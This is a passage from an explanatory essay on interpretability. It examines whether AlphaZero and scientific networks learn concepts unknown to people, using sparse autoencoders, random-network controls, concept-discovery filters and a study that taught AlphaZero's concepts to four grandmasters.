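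Some of the residual may also come from chance in training. A network normally gives the same evaluation each time it is run on a position, but another network trained in the same way may give a different one. The four AlphaZero networks that differed on the Ruy Lopez show how large such differences can be. We shouldn't expect human concepts to explain evaluations that vary from one AlphaZero network to another.

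A second network can help estimate how much of the residual is of this kind. Suppose two networks' evaluations have a correlation of 0.85. If each evaluation is a shared part plus unrelated quirks, and the quirks are equally large in both networks, the shared part accounts for 85% of the variation. If the listed human concepts explain 70% of the variation, all of it in the shared part, another 15% is common to both networks but not explained by those concepts.

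Lampinen and colleagues warn against treating everything that two systems don't share as noise. Their warning is about comparisons of internal activity, where two systems can do the same calculation in ways that don't predict each other. Comparing evaluations or moves avoids much of this problem, but the differences could still include a good idea that only one network learned. The remaining 15% could be human concepts that nobody listed, familiar concepts combined in a way that the combiner can't express, or distinctions that no player has ever made.

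## What do methods that need no list of human concepts find?

A list of concepts can't include a distinction that no human has ever made, so it can show only that the network contains something the list doesn't cover. Other methods look for recurring patterns in the network's activations and name them afterwards. Researchers call these patterns *features*, and in principle a feature could be something that no one has a word for.

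### How to extract features without labels

McGrath and colleagues tried one such method on AlphaZero, *non-negative matrix factorisation*. The 16,384 activations in each main layer consist of 256 for each of the 64 squares, and none of them is negative. The method approximates the 256 numbers for a square as a sum of a few fixed patterns:

activations ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + …

The method chooses the patterns, and the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on for each square, to make the squared error small over many positions. Because neither the patterns nor the amounts can be negative, one pattern can't cancel part of another, so the patterns tend to look like parts of a whole. The researchers displayed the amounts on a chessboard. Some patterns seemed to mark threats or moves that the opponent could make, but most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

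Factorisation normally uses fewer patterns than there are activations. A network could represent many more concepts than it has activations, provided that only a few of them matter for any one input. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network designed for this case. It has a large dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in the layer's activations. For each input, it calculates an amount for every feature, most of them zero, and adds up the features in those amounts to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

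average of (squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the amounts)

The penalty resembles the one on AlphaZero's sparse probes, but the formula contains no human concepts. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest amounts for each input.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and some input gives (3, 4). The dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The amounts add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. If λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature.

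The autoencoder's objective rewards short descriptions of the activations, and the shortest description may not use the network's own units. Suppose the network uses the first activation for the bishop pair and the second for how open the position is, and the two often occur together in this proportion. The autoencoder then does better on this objective by learning a feature for "bishop pair in an open position", although the network keeps the two ideas apart.

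### Features in chess and Othello networks

Board games are good for testing sparse autoencoders because code can check what each feature responds to. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and at least 500 on a chess network with the same design. The chess network had learned to predict the moves in 16 million human games on Lichess using only lists of moves.

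The main concepts were simple facts such as "there is a white knight on f3", 768 of them in chess and 128 in Othello. The researchers scored how well a feature matches a concept using F1, which combines *precision* (the share of the feature's activations that occur when the concept is present) and *recall* (the share of the concept's occurrences in which the feature activates).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

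They took the F1 score of the best feature for each concept and averaged these scores. They also tried to rebuild whole boards from the features. If a feature had at least 95% precision for a piece on a square, they took its activation to mean that the piece was there. They then scored the resulting board with F1.

| | Chess: best single feature | Chess: whole board | Othello: best single feature | Othello: whole board |
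|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An autoencoder trained without board labels recovered most of the board state, and comparison with a random network shows that this depended on the network's training. Probes recovered more, so the autoencoder missed some of the information in the network's activations.

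The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 in chess suggests that the features divide up the board differently from how people do. Often several features each respond to some of the positions with a knight on f3, and no single feature responds to all of them. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the first score counts every concept equally, including rare ones like a white king on h8, while the second counts only pieces on boards that occurred.

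Karvonen and colleagues also found features for strategic ideas, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. But they acknowledge that their scores depend on which concepts they chose, and they did not count the features that matched none of them. Their chess network learned from human games, so we can infer little from it about what a self-taught program would learn.

### How many features match what people know?

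Biology has large databases of human concepts, so researchers can count matches and misses. ESM-2 is a language model trained to fill in hidden parts of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) rewrote the 320 activations in each ESM-2 layer as 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-annotated proteins, and counted a match if F1 was above 0.5.

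In the best layer, 2,548 features, about a quarter of the total, matched a concept. Together they covered 143 of the 433 concepts. At most 46 of the 320 original activations (14%) matched a concept, and they covered only 15 concepts. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the procedure, no feature matched any of the biological concepts, though hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid.

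The number of matches depends on the scoring formula. One feature responds only to two positions in a type of region called a tyrosine recombinase domain. These domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's ordinary recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere in it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1. Their choice seems reasonable, but the feature would have counted as unmatched under the ordinary formula.

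Models of single cells give similar results. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer and scGPT, two networks each trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether any entry in five biological databases contained unusually many of them. He found a match for 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's.

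A match with a database entry can also be misleading. Kendiukhov compared the features with experiments that switched off individual genes, including 48 that regulate other genes. Only 3 of the 48 produced a feature response specific to the genes they control. The networks seem to have learned which genes tend to be active together. This correlates with regulation, and a feature that reflects either one can match a database entry.

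The remaining 48% or 69% can't be read as the alien share of what these networks know, because it may depend on the number of features, which researchers choose in advance. Geneformer's autoencoders had room for 4,608 features in each layer and used nearly all of them. A larger autoencoder might split one matched feature into ten narrow ones or add a thousand unmatched ones, which could change the percentage without any change to the network.

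### Have unmatched features turned out to be real?

Several features have revealed gaps in the databases. One of ESM-2's features responds to a conserved position in the Nudix box, a known protein motif. It also responded strongly to a protein that has no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot but does have one in InterPro, another database. Another feature responded to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists know about but Swiss-Prot had not annotated. The databases are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main collection of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding one by experiment takes so much work.

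The best-known case in genomics is Evo 2, a network trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that one of the network's features responds to known prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. The feature also responds to regions that a standard detection program had missed but that contain typical prophage genes. It responds to the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence, even after researchers scramble the letters. A scrambled snippet contains no viral sequence, so "viral DNA" only approximately describes what the feature detects.

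*LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the feature picks them out cleanly in some genomes but is noisy in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. That is impressive for a feature learned without labels, though researchers needed known prophages to find it among the thousands of others.

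GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, may have learned to track sea ice, although it has no sea-ice variable in its input or output. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found one feature that rises and falls with the extent of Arctic sea ice and another that does the same for the Antarctic. They suggest that GraphCast inferred the ice from the weather, but acknowledge that they showed only a correlation. Anything tied to the polar seasons would roughly follow the ice, and even features from a GraphCast with random weights had yearly cycles. A better test would be whether each feature follows the ice in years when there is unusually little of it for the season.

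In all these cases, people already had the concept, even though they lacked a label for it or the network's developers had left out a variable. The closest thing to a new discovery is in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, where features linked to heat resistance pointed to known stabilising amino acids and to some that nobody had identified as stabilising. The new ones remain candidates until someone changes them in the laboratory and measures the effect.

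### Human concepts return when someone names a feature

Researchers can extract features from a network without using human concepts, but they need human concepts to interpret the features. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, labelled GraphCast's features by measuring how unusual each of eight standard weather variables was where the feature was active. This method can only produce labels that a meteorologist would recognise, such as "ascent" or "vorticity".

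Language models can write more flexible descriptions. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 40 proteins for each of 1,200 features, along with how strongly each protein activated the feature and information about the protein from Swiss-Prot. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's activation on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.72. How well a feature matched Swiss-Prot concepts was only weakly correlated with how accurate Claude's predictions were (0.11), so many unmatched features can be described too.

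The model that writes the descriptions was trained on human writing, so it can only describe a feature in human terms. If a feature responds to one family of proteins for a reason nobody knows, "proteins of this family" may predict its activation quite well without capturing the property the network detects. Claude also saw the database's information on the new proteins, which makes family resemblance easier to use. A good description is evidence that people can say roughly *when* a feature is active. A poor one could mean that the feature is alien, that it is noise, or that Claude missed something a specialist would have seen.

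Intervening on a named feature can show whether its name is useful. GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly tropical cyclones strengthen. Gu and Last returned a feature associated with convection to its normal level during seven storms, and the predicted fall in central pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 hPa. Doing the same to unrelated features that were active about as often changed the predicted fall by less than 0.1 hPa. Amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when they chose the best strength for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the strength from the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. The feature clearly affects the predicted storms, but adjusting it does not control convection predictably.

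### Do random networks give equally good features?

Networks with random weights do about as well as trained ones on a popular measure of whether features are interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages were ones that activate the feature.

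In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control in which each word got fresh random activations every time it appeared. In smaller models, the trained network scored higher than the random one. As the earlier results on probes suggest, random layers preserve a lot of information about their input, so an autoencoder can find interpretable features in them, such as "the word *cat*", that the network did not learn.

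Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones: how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. This spread (the *entropy*) is 0 bits if a feature responds to only one token and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. They caution that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. The control with fresh random activations also had high entropy. They also say they are not claiming that sparse autoencoders fail to find what trained networks have learned.

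Two differences may explain why random networks did so badly in chess and proteins. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language, where meaningful concepts are often rare and so suit a method that looks for sparse features. The tests also differed. Karvonen and colleagues and Simon and Zou checked for particular concepts that a network has to compute, such as which piece stands on a square after 20 moves, whereas Heap and colleagues checked whether a feature fits *some* description, even one as simple as "the word *cat*".

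This is a problem for anyone looking for alien features. A feature that matches no concept on the list can't pass a test for particular concepts, so the only test left for it is the one that random networks also pass.

### Do autoencoders find the features that are there?

To check whether sparse autoencoders recover a network's true features, researchers need data whose true features they already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 features as random directions in a space of 100 activations. Each artificial input was a sum of about 20 of these features. The researchers gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, neither of which anyone knows for a real network.

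In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance.

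The test is hard because it squeezes 3,200 features into 100 activations, though the features' independence makes it easier. The autoencoders missed the rare features. That is still worrying for a search for alien concepts in chess, because a pattern that players have missed for centuries is probably rare.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested autoencoders on two real language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, comparing normal training with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random. In the "soft-frozen" version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal training and 0.5 for guessing. The soft-frozen version also did about as well as normal training at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing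 facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

However, the soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. A feature that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions almost never come close to 0.6, so these features could learn quite a lot.

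The strictly frozen versions are fairer examples of randomness, and most of their results were worse. One type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variance when its random directions could not move at all, compared with 85% after normal training, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. The exception was detecting concepts with a single feature, where a frozen dictionary matched normal training at one setting (0.70). With more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict against the method. That seems right, because the trained features beat the frozen random ones on several measures, though by less than people had assumed from the usual scores.

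### Different runs and missing pieces

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same network can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared about 30% of their features. It is hard to call a feature one of the network's own units if it appears in one run and not the next.

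One reply is that the features' overall organisation stays the same even when individual features vary. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast and looked for features that track cyclones. The best feature for a cyclone's position had an F1 score between 0.35 and 0.51, depending on the run. In one run it scored far higher than the second-best feature, and in another the two were nearly equal. But in every run, several features carried information about position, and some of them also followed the shape of the pressure field.

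This is fairly weak evidence of stability. Liu and colleagues calculated the spread over only the top four features in each run, so it had to be between 1 and 4. For the shape of the pressure field, it varied from 1.2 to 2.9, more than half of the possible range.

The features also leave part of the activations unexplained. Kendiukhov's autoencoders missed between 15% and 23% of the variance in Geneformer's layers. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied this error in language models and found that a weighted sum of the original activations could predict about half of it. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. The error therefore has structure, and some of it probably consists of features that the dictionary has not learned. Even if every feature in a dictionary had a human name, the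 network could still be using alien concepts in the part that the dictionary misses.

### Four readings of an unmatched feature

A feature that matches no known concept may be alien, but it could also be a concept missing from the database, a fragment or mixture of known concepts, or an artefact. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
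| Missing from the database | Another database lists it, or a specialist recognises it from examples |
| Fragment or mixture | It is active almost only where a known concept is present, or a simple combination of known concepts predicts it |
| Artefact | It disappears with a new random seed, a random network yields one just like it, or it follows the network's wiring instead of the input |
| Alien | It passes the checks above, affects what the network does, and predicts something about the world that experts can't |

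Fragments of human concepts are probably common. Examples include the feature for two positions in a recombinase domain and the features that each detect some of the knights on f3. A fragment typically has high precision and low recall for its concept. A feature that requires two concepts at once, such as "bishop pair in an open position", would show the same pattern for each. Mixtures are harder to spot when a feature responds to either of two concepts, because its precision for each may be only moderate. Researchers could look for mixtures by trying to predict the feature from two or three known concepts at a time. The combinations should be small, since a large enough model could predict almost any feature from a long list of concepts.

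Work on the weather model GraphCast shows why one test isn't enough to identify an artefact. The model does its calculations on a mesh of points covering the globe, and MacMillan and Ouellette found features that are active at particular mesh points regardless of the weather, which they called spurious. Gu and Last confirmed that one of these features stayed in place when they rotated the weather around the globe. But removing it increased the error in a standard two-day forecast measure by 19%, while removing a feature that was tied to land and covered a similar area made almost no difference.

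The network depends on the mesh feature, so the feature isn't an artefact of the autoencoder. It isn't a discovery about the atmosphere either. A meteorologist has no concept for it, but an engineer who knows the mesh can easily say where it is active. Many of the other mesh features had smaller effects, and Gu and Last don't yet know what this one does. They suggested that it might carry local signals to distant regions, but a preliminary test didn't support this. An alien-looking feature in a chess network could likewise be internal bookkeeping that a chess player could learn nothing from.

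Removing a feature may have no effect because another feature carries the same information, so the lack of effect doesn't prove that the feature is an artefact. The case for calling a feature alien also depends on how thoroughly people have looked for other explanations. A new database or specialist could show that a seemingly alien feature is a familiar one, as happened with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello.

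The clearest sign of an alien concept would be that it carries information about the world outside the network. Proteins allow a direct test of this. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that when a mutation silences one of ESM-2's features at more positions, the protein loses more function in laboratory measurements. The autoencoders were not trained on those measurements. The features matched known annotations, but researchers could run the same test on features that don't.

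In chess, researchers could use game results to check whether an unmatched feature marks something that grandmasters miss. Suppose grandmasters judge 1,000 positions to be equal, and the feature is active in half of them. If strong engines play out all the positions, and White scores 60% from those 500 and 50% from the rest, the feature marks an advantage that the grandmasters missed. This would not show whether grandmasters could learn to see the advantage. Researchers who looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's search set out to test whether grandmasters could learn such concepts.

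## Did AlphaZero know things that grandmasters did not?

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. They published this work first as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), and then in the 2025 journal article that the M and H sets come from. Their method requires no list of human concepts and uses AlphaZero's search as well as its network, so they could use it to look for the idea behind a plan, which may not be visible in any single position.

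### Finding the idea behind a plan

Before AlphaZero plays a move, its search explores a tree of possible continuations and picks the most promising line of play. The researchers compared that line with worse lines from the same tree. If the chosen line has a purpose, such as making the pieces more active, some quantity in the network's activations should be higher along it than along the rejected ones. So they looked for a list of weights v such that

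v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

Here z⁺ₜ is a layer's activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the lists of weights that meet these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most weights to zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the conditions as printed, so a working version has to require some gap between the two sides of the inequality.

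Suppose a layer has three activations. After one move, they are (2, 0, 4) on the chosen line and (1, 0, 1) on the rejected one. After two moves, they are (1, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 1). The differences are (1, 0, 3) and (−1, 1, 2). If the gap must be at least 1, the smallest weights that work are (0, 0, 0.5), which give gaps of 1.5 and 1. The candidate concept is whatever the third activation stands for.

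A real layer has up to 16,384 activations, and there are probably far fewer comparisons to satisfy, so some direction will almost always separate the lines, even if it means nothing in any other position. Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, which rules out more directions. They also used only those positions from AlphaZero's games in which the network and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves, to target concepts learned late in training. They still expected many of the directions they found to represent known concepts or quirks of a single position.

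*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends this approach by training a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between the better and worse lines.

### Two filters

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. The researchers collected *prototypes*, other positions in which the same direction separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an early checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest one whose top move matched the final network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. They trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

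In the published examples, students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed at a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The article ties that figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so some concepts may have been removed before any student was trained on them. A concept that passed the filter isn't necessarily new to people. The published examples use a student from 16,000 steps into training, and McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts became readable in AlphaZero only from about 32,000 steps, so such a student could improve by learning something every club player knows. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so the prototypes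 may partly have been good general training.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and calculated the main directions in which the activations varied for each source. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from each set of directions, varying the number of directions they used. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the grandmasters' for every number. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 out of 1,000 candidates.

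The novelty filter only compares two errors, so a vector passes if the error is 4% with directions from AlphaZero's games and 5% with directions from human games, even though the human directions then capture nearly all of it. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which gives those games an advantage, though it can't be overwhelming, since more than a quarter of the vectors failed. It would help to know how many ordinary concepts, such as the bishop pair, pass the same test.

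### Do AlphaZero's games contain more than human games?

Schut and colleagues compared *ranks* to show that there was something new to find. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0) have rank 1, and adding (0, 1) raises the rank to 2. The researchers used 17,184 positions from each source.

| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
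|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions at layer 19, a difference of about 5%. The researchers searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23, where the gap was largest. The ranks of the raw input are almost equal, so they argue that the gap doesn't come from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

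The input ranks can't rule that out, because two sets of positions can have equal input ranks and still differ in which features occur together. Let a be 1 if a position has the bishop pair and 0 otherwise, let b be 1 if the position is open and 0 otherwise, and suppose a layer outputs a, b and h = max(0, a + b − 1). If human games include positions with either feature but never both, h is always 0 and the layer's rank is 2. If AlphaZero's games also include positions with both, the layer's rank is 3, even though the input rank is still 2 and neither feature is new.

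Random weights could produce the same effect, and the published ranks don't include an untrained copy of AlphaZero, which would be a useful baseline. Rank is therefore a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, and Schut and colleagues present it only as an informal measure.

Measuring both sets of games with AlphaZero's network could bias the comparison toward AlphaZero's games. A distinction that human players use but AlphaZero ignores adds nothing to the rank of the human games. The network also trained on positions like those in its own games, so it may separate them more finely. Repeating the comparison with a network trained on human games, such as Maia-2, would show whether each network gives a higher rank to the kind of game it trained on.

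### Teaching four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess about the preprint, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmaster chose a move in four puzzles per concept, all of them prototypes.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
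3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody described the concepts to the players or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

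In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice because Black's pawn has moved, and would otherwise be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to sacrifice a pawn near its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". That grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

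The players also called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", though Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the general idea of provoking a weakness is not new to people.

### Why might the scores have risen?

The study had some good controls. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random, so neither set should have been systematically easier, and the players couldn't succeed by remembering answers.

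With so few puzzles, luck is still a concern. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Based on their own counts, the standard error would be about 0.32 even if the gains and losses were spread as evenly as possible. The gain would then still be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

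A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, while the student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might learn to look for quiet moves and long-term sacrifices in every puzzle. That would raise the player's score, which measures agreement with AlphaZero, even if the player understood none of the particular concepts.

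Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would weaker players. This is plausible, but even an elite player can learn what kind of answer a particular set of puzzles tends to have. The researchers could have tested this by adding puzzles based on another player's concepts to the last phase. If a grandmaster improved as much on these untaught concepts as on the taught ones, the improvement would be general.

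*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection, that strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a move in the calculation. The bishop puzzle fits this well, since every grandmaster knows about provoking weaknesses and the hard part is seeing that one pawn move makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. This could explain why the players missed so many of AlphaZero's moves at first. It explains their improvement less well, since their ability to calculate presumably didn't change much during the study.

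AlphaZero found moves that these grandmasters missed, and the players probably learned something from seeing its solutions. It is less clear that they learned the 13 concepts. Later work sometimes cites the study in support of stronger claims. For example, *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) cites it as evidence that expert models often have superhuman knowledge.

### New concepts or new combinations?

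Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with what people already know as "superhuman knowledge". They say that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. They also measured how the vector for the concept in the two puzzles above relates to those for human concepts, and found connections to space and recapturing. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats an idea as relevant. It puts less weight on material, for example, and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

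AlphaZero may have no new concepts, only better judgment about old ones. Schut and colleagues argue that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because words come with existing ideas attached. That is a fair point, but it makes the claim of novelty harder to test. They admit that it isn't obvious what concept the two puzzles share. If players can't say either, the best evidence for a single concept would be that studying some of the examples helps more with the others than studying equally difficult positions does. Schut and colleagues found some evidence of this kind in the student networks, but none in the grandmasters.

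Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, avoid the problem of description by starting with explicit rules. A language model writes short programs that return true or false for a chess position, and the method keeps those that return true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. The method doesn't use an engine's activations, so it can't show what the engine represents. Many of the resulting rules are familiar, such as being ahead in material or having the bishop pair. But one returns true if the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. That rule is easy to understand, though players probably don't think in those terms.

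The rules explain only part of why an engine prefers a move. To test them, Press and Golubev took 100 positions, each with a better and a worse move, and used Stockfish to play on from them. They checked the rules on three kinds of unseen outcome: the better move keeps the advantage, the worse move loses it, or the better move comes first and a later mistake loses the advantage. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy on the three. The best language model's rules averaged 0.296. This is lower than the average of about 0.35 expected from random answers, because real rules often give the same answer to a whole group of similar positions and score zero if that answer is wrong. When the same model was asked directly for an explanation, it scored only 0.031.

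Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the ones built from discovered rules in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, so the preference might be due to chance.

### Hard to discover, but possible to learn

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with the control group that the grandmaster study lacked. The researchers recruited 1,155 people to play a game in which they moved through a network and gained or lost points on each link. The best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach links worth 400 points each. The researchers arranged the players in groups of five generations, and each generation after the first could watch and copy players from the one before.

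In 15 groups made up only of people, one of 600 participants discovered the strategy. Another 15 groups had three machine players, in the first generation only. In nine of these groups, people in every later generation used the strategy. In each later generation, about 30% to 50% of the people in the machine groups described it in writing. Each network was new, so people couldn't succeed by copying particular moves.

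Losing points now to gain more later is a familiar idea that resembles a sacrifice in chess. Yet almost nobody thought to use it here without seeing it first. An idea's absence from human play is therefore poor evidence that people can't understand it.

Professional Go games also offer evidence, though without a control group. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the outcomes in different areas of the board depend on one another. This *tension* was fairly stable in professional games from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 after AlphaGo's victory, and then stayed high. Recent professional games are closer to those of the engine Leela Zero than older ones are. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo, and only its timing links it to earlier Go programs. The measure also relies on an engine's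 estimates of who will control each point, so it isn't an independent description of how people see the board.

These results support the earlier point that the categories "convergent" and "alien" leave out concepts that people don't have yet but could learn. Players may learn to use such a concept without being able to state it, which is roughly what the grandmaster study was meant to show.

Teaching can reveal only concepts that people are able to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that some machine discoveries are beyond human learning, such as those of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level but hasn't yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. If AlphaZero has chess concepts like this, a grandmaster's score would not improve after the lesson. Scores did not rise for five of the 13 concepts, but each phase had only four puzzles per concept,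 so the cause could equally be bad luck, poor examples or a vector that never represented a single idea.
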